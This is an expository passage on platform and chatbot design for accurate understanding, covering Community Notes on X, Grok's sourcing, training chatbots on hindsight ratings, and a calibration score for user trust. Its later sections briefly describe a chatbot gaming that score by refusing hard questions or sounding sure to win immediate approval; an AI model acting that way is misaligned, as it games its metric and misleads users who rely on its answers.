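Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. The measures include the amount of support and opposition in each group. In a replay of past data, this rule reproduced about three-quarters of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. Raters found the additions about as helpful as the notes only X's system had published. When both systems published a note, the rule did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. The rule has not run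 on a live platform.

Organised groups can also manipulate the ratings. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can gain influence by pretending to agree with the other side.

X's code also never displays a Community Note whose author says the post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Volunteers had written notes confirming 1,557 of these posts, but X displayed none of those notes. Only 3.3% of the posts examined had any note displayed.

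Grok answered about thirty questions for every post in the sample with a displayed note, and it could tell people that a post was true. But only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, which does little to help readers decide whether to trust them.

Finally, readers may doubt a false post once it is corrected but still trust the account that wrote it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that authors whose posts receive notes don't seem to lose a meaningful number of followers.

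### Chatbots and ratings in hindsight

A chatbot's user can rate an answer much more accurately after acting on it. Someone who asks whether they need a visa may be pleased to hear that they don't, until an airline turns them away. With invented figures:

| Answer | Users who approve at once | Users who approve after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| "No", which is wrong | 90% | 5% |
| A suggestion to check with the embassy | 50% | 80% |

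Training the chatbot on the ratings in the first column would teach it to sound sure, while using those in the second would teach it to admit doubt. But companies would have to wait weeks for the second column's ratings, and many users would never return to give one.

Developers could instead have an AI model simulate what would probably happen if the user followed the advice, and show raters this description before they judge the answer. The result would depend on how accurate the simulation was. If the model wrongly simulated the traveller being admitted without a visa, the trip would appear to go smoothly and the rater would approve the bad answer. Waiting for real consequences would still miss mistakes that people never discover.

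### Rewarding users' confidence when it matches accuracy

For questions with known answers, developers can test trust without waiting. They show people a chatbot's answers, as Wen and colleagues did, and ask how likely each one is to be right. A company could use such a test as a target by giving each answer this score:

score = 1 − (user's confidence − truth)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and truth is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take a chatbot that is right 70% of the time:

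| User's confidence in right answers | User's confidence in wrong answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.750 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.790 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.945 |

In the second row, people trust the chatbot the right amount on average but can't tell which answers to doubt. The score is much higher in the third row because people's confidence falls when the chatbot is wrong. A chatbot might cause this by showing its evidence, or by expressing doubt when it has reason to.

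The chatbot could also raise its score by refusing hard questions, so developers would have to count refusals as well. They can calculate the score only for questions whose answers they know, so a chatbot might learn to express doubt carefully on quiz-like questions but remain too confident when people ask about their own lives.

### Cost, privacy and who writes the questions

Writing good test questions takes work. For their study of web searches, Yu and colleagues tried out questions on eleven topics, with 100 people per topic, and discarded any questions that were too easy, too hard or ambiguous. A news feed would need new questions every day. An AI model could write them cheaply, but someone would still have to check the answers, especially for breaking news. A platform could reduce the cost by testing only a sample of articles and relying on its prediction model for the rest, but this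 would lead to more errors.

Privacy is a harder problem for personalised designs. A record of what someone doesn't know about medicine, money or politics would be valuable to advertisers and to anyone who wanted to mislead that person. In Syed and Collins-Thompson's trial, people learned far more per 1,000 words from the version without personalisation than from Google's results, though less than from the personalised version. A company could therefore keep much of the efficiency gain without recording what each user doesn't know. The sampled-question design needs even less information, because the platform can add up the answers for each article and delete the record of who gave them.

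Whoever writes the questions decides what counts as understanding. They could ask readers of an article about a new voting law what the law requires, how many people the law might prevent from voting, or how much fraud it might stop. Even if each question had a correct answer, the choice of question would favour some articles over others. A platform might have people with opposed views rate the questions before it uses them, as Community Notes does with notes. This would remove some slanted questions, but perhaps also the ones that matter most on a divisive subject.

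Some people object that platforms should not decide what users ought to understand. A company that ranked political news by how users answered its own questions would have considerable power over public debate, and a government could press it to choose convenient questions. Companies already affect public knowledge indirectly when they decide how much weight to give a reply or a long view, but that is still different from writing a list of approved answers.

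The objection has much less force when the user has set the goal. Someone who asks a search engine how vaccines work, or a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, wants to understand the answer correctly. Testing whether people do holds the company to what it offered them. In a feed, a narrower test could check whether people who choose to open an article get what its headline promised. The company would still decide how much the results should affect ranking. For political news, it would be safer to publish the questions and their weight, or to use the results only to check the feed, not to rank it.
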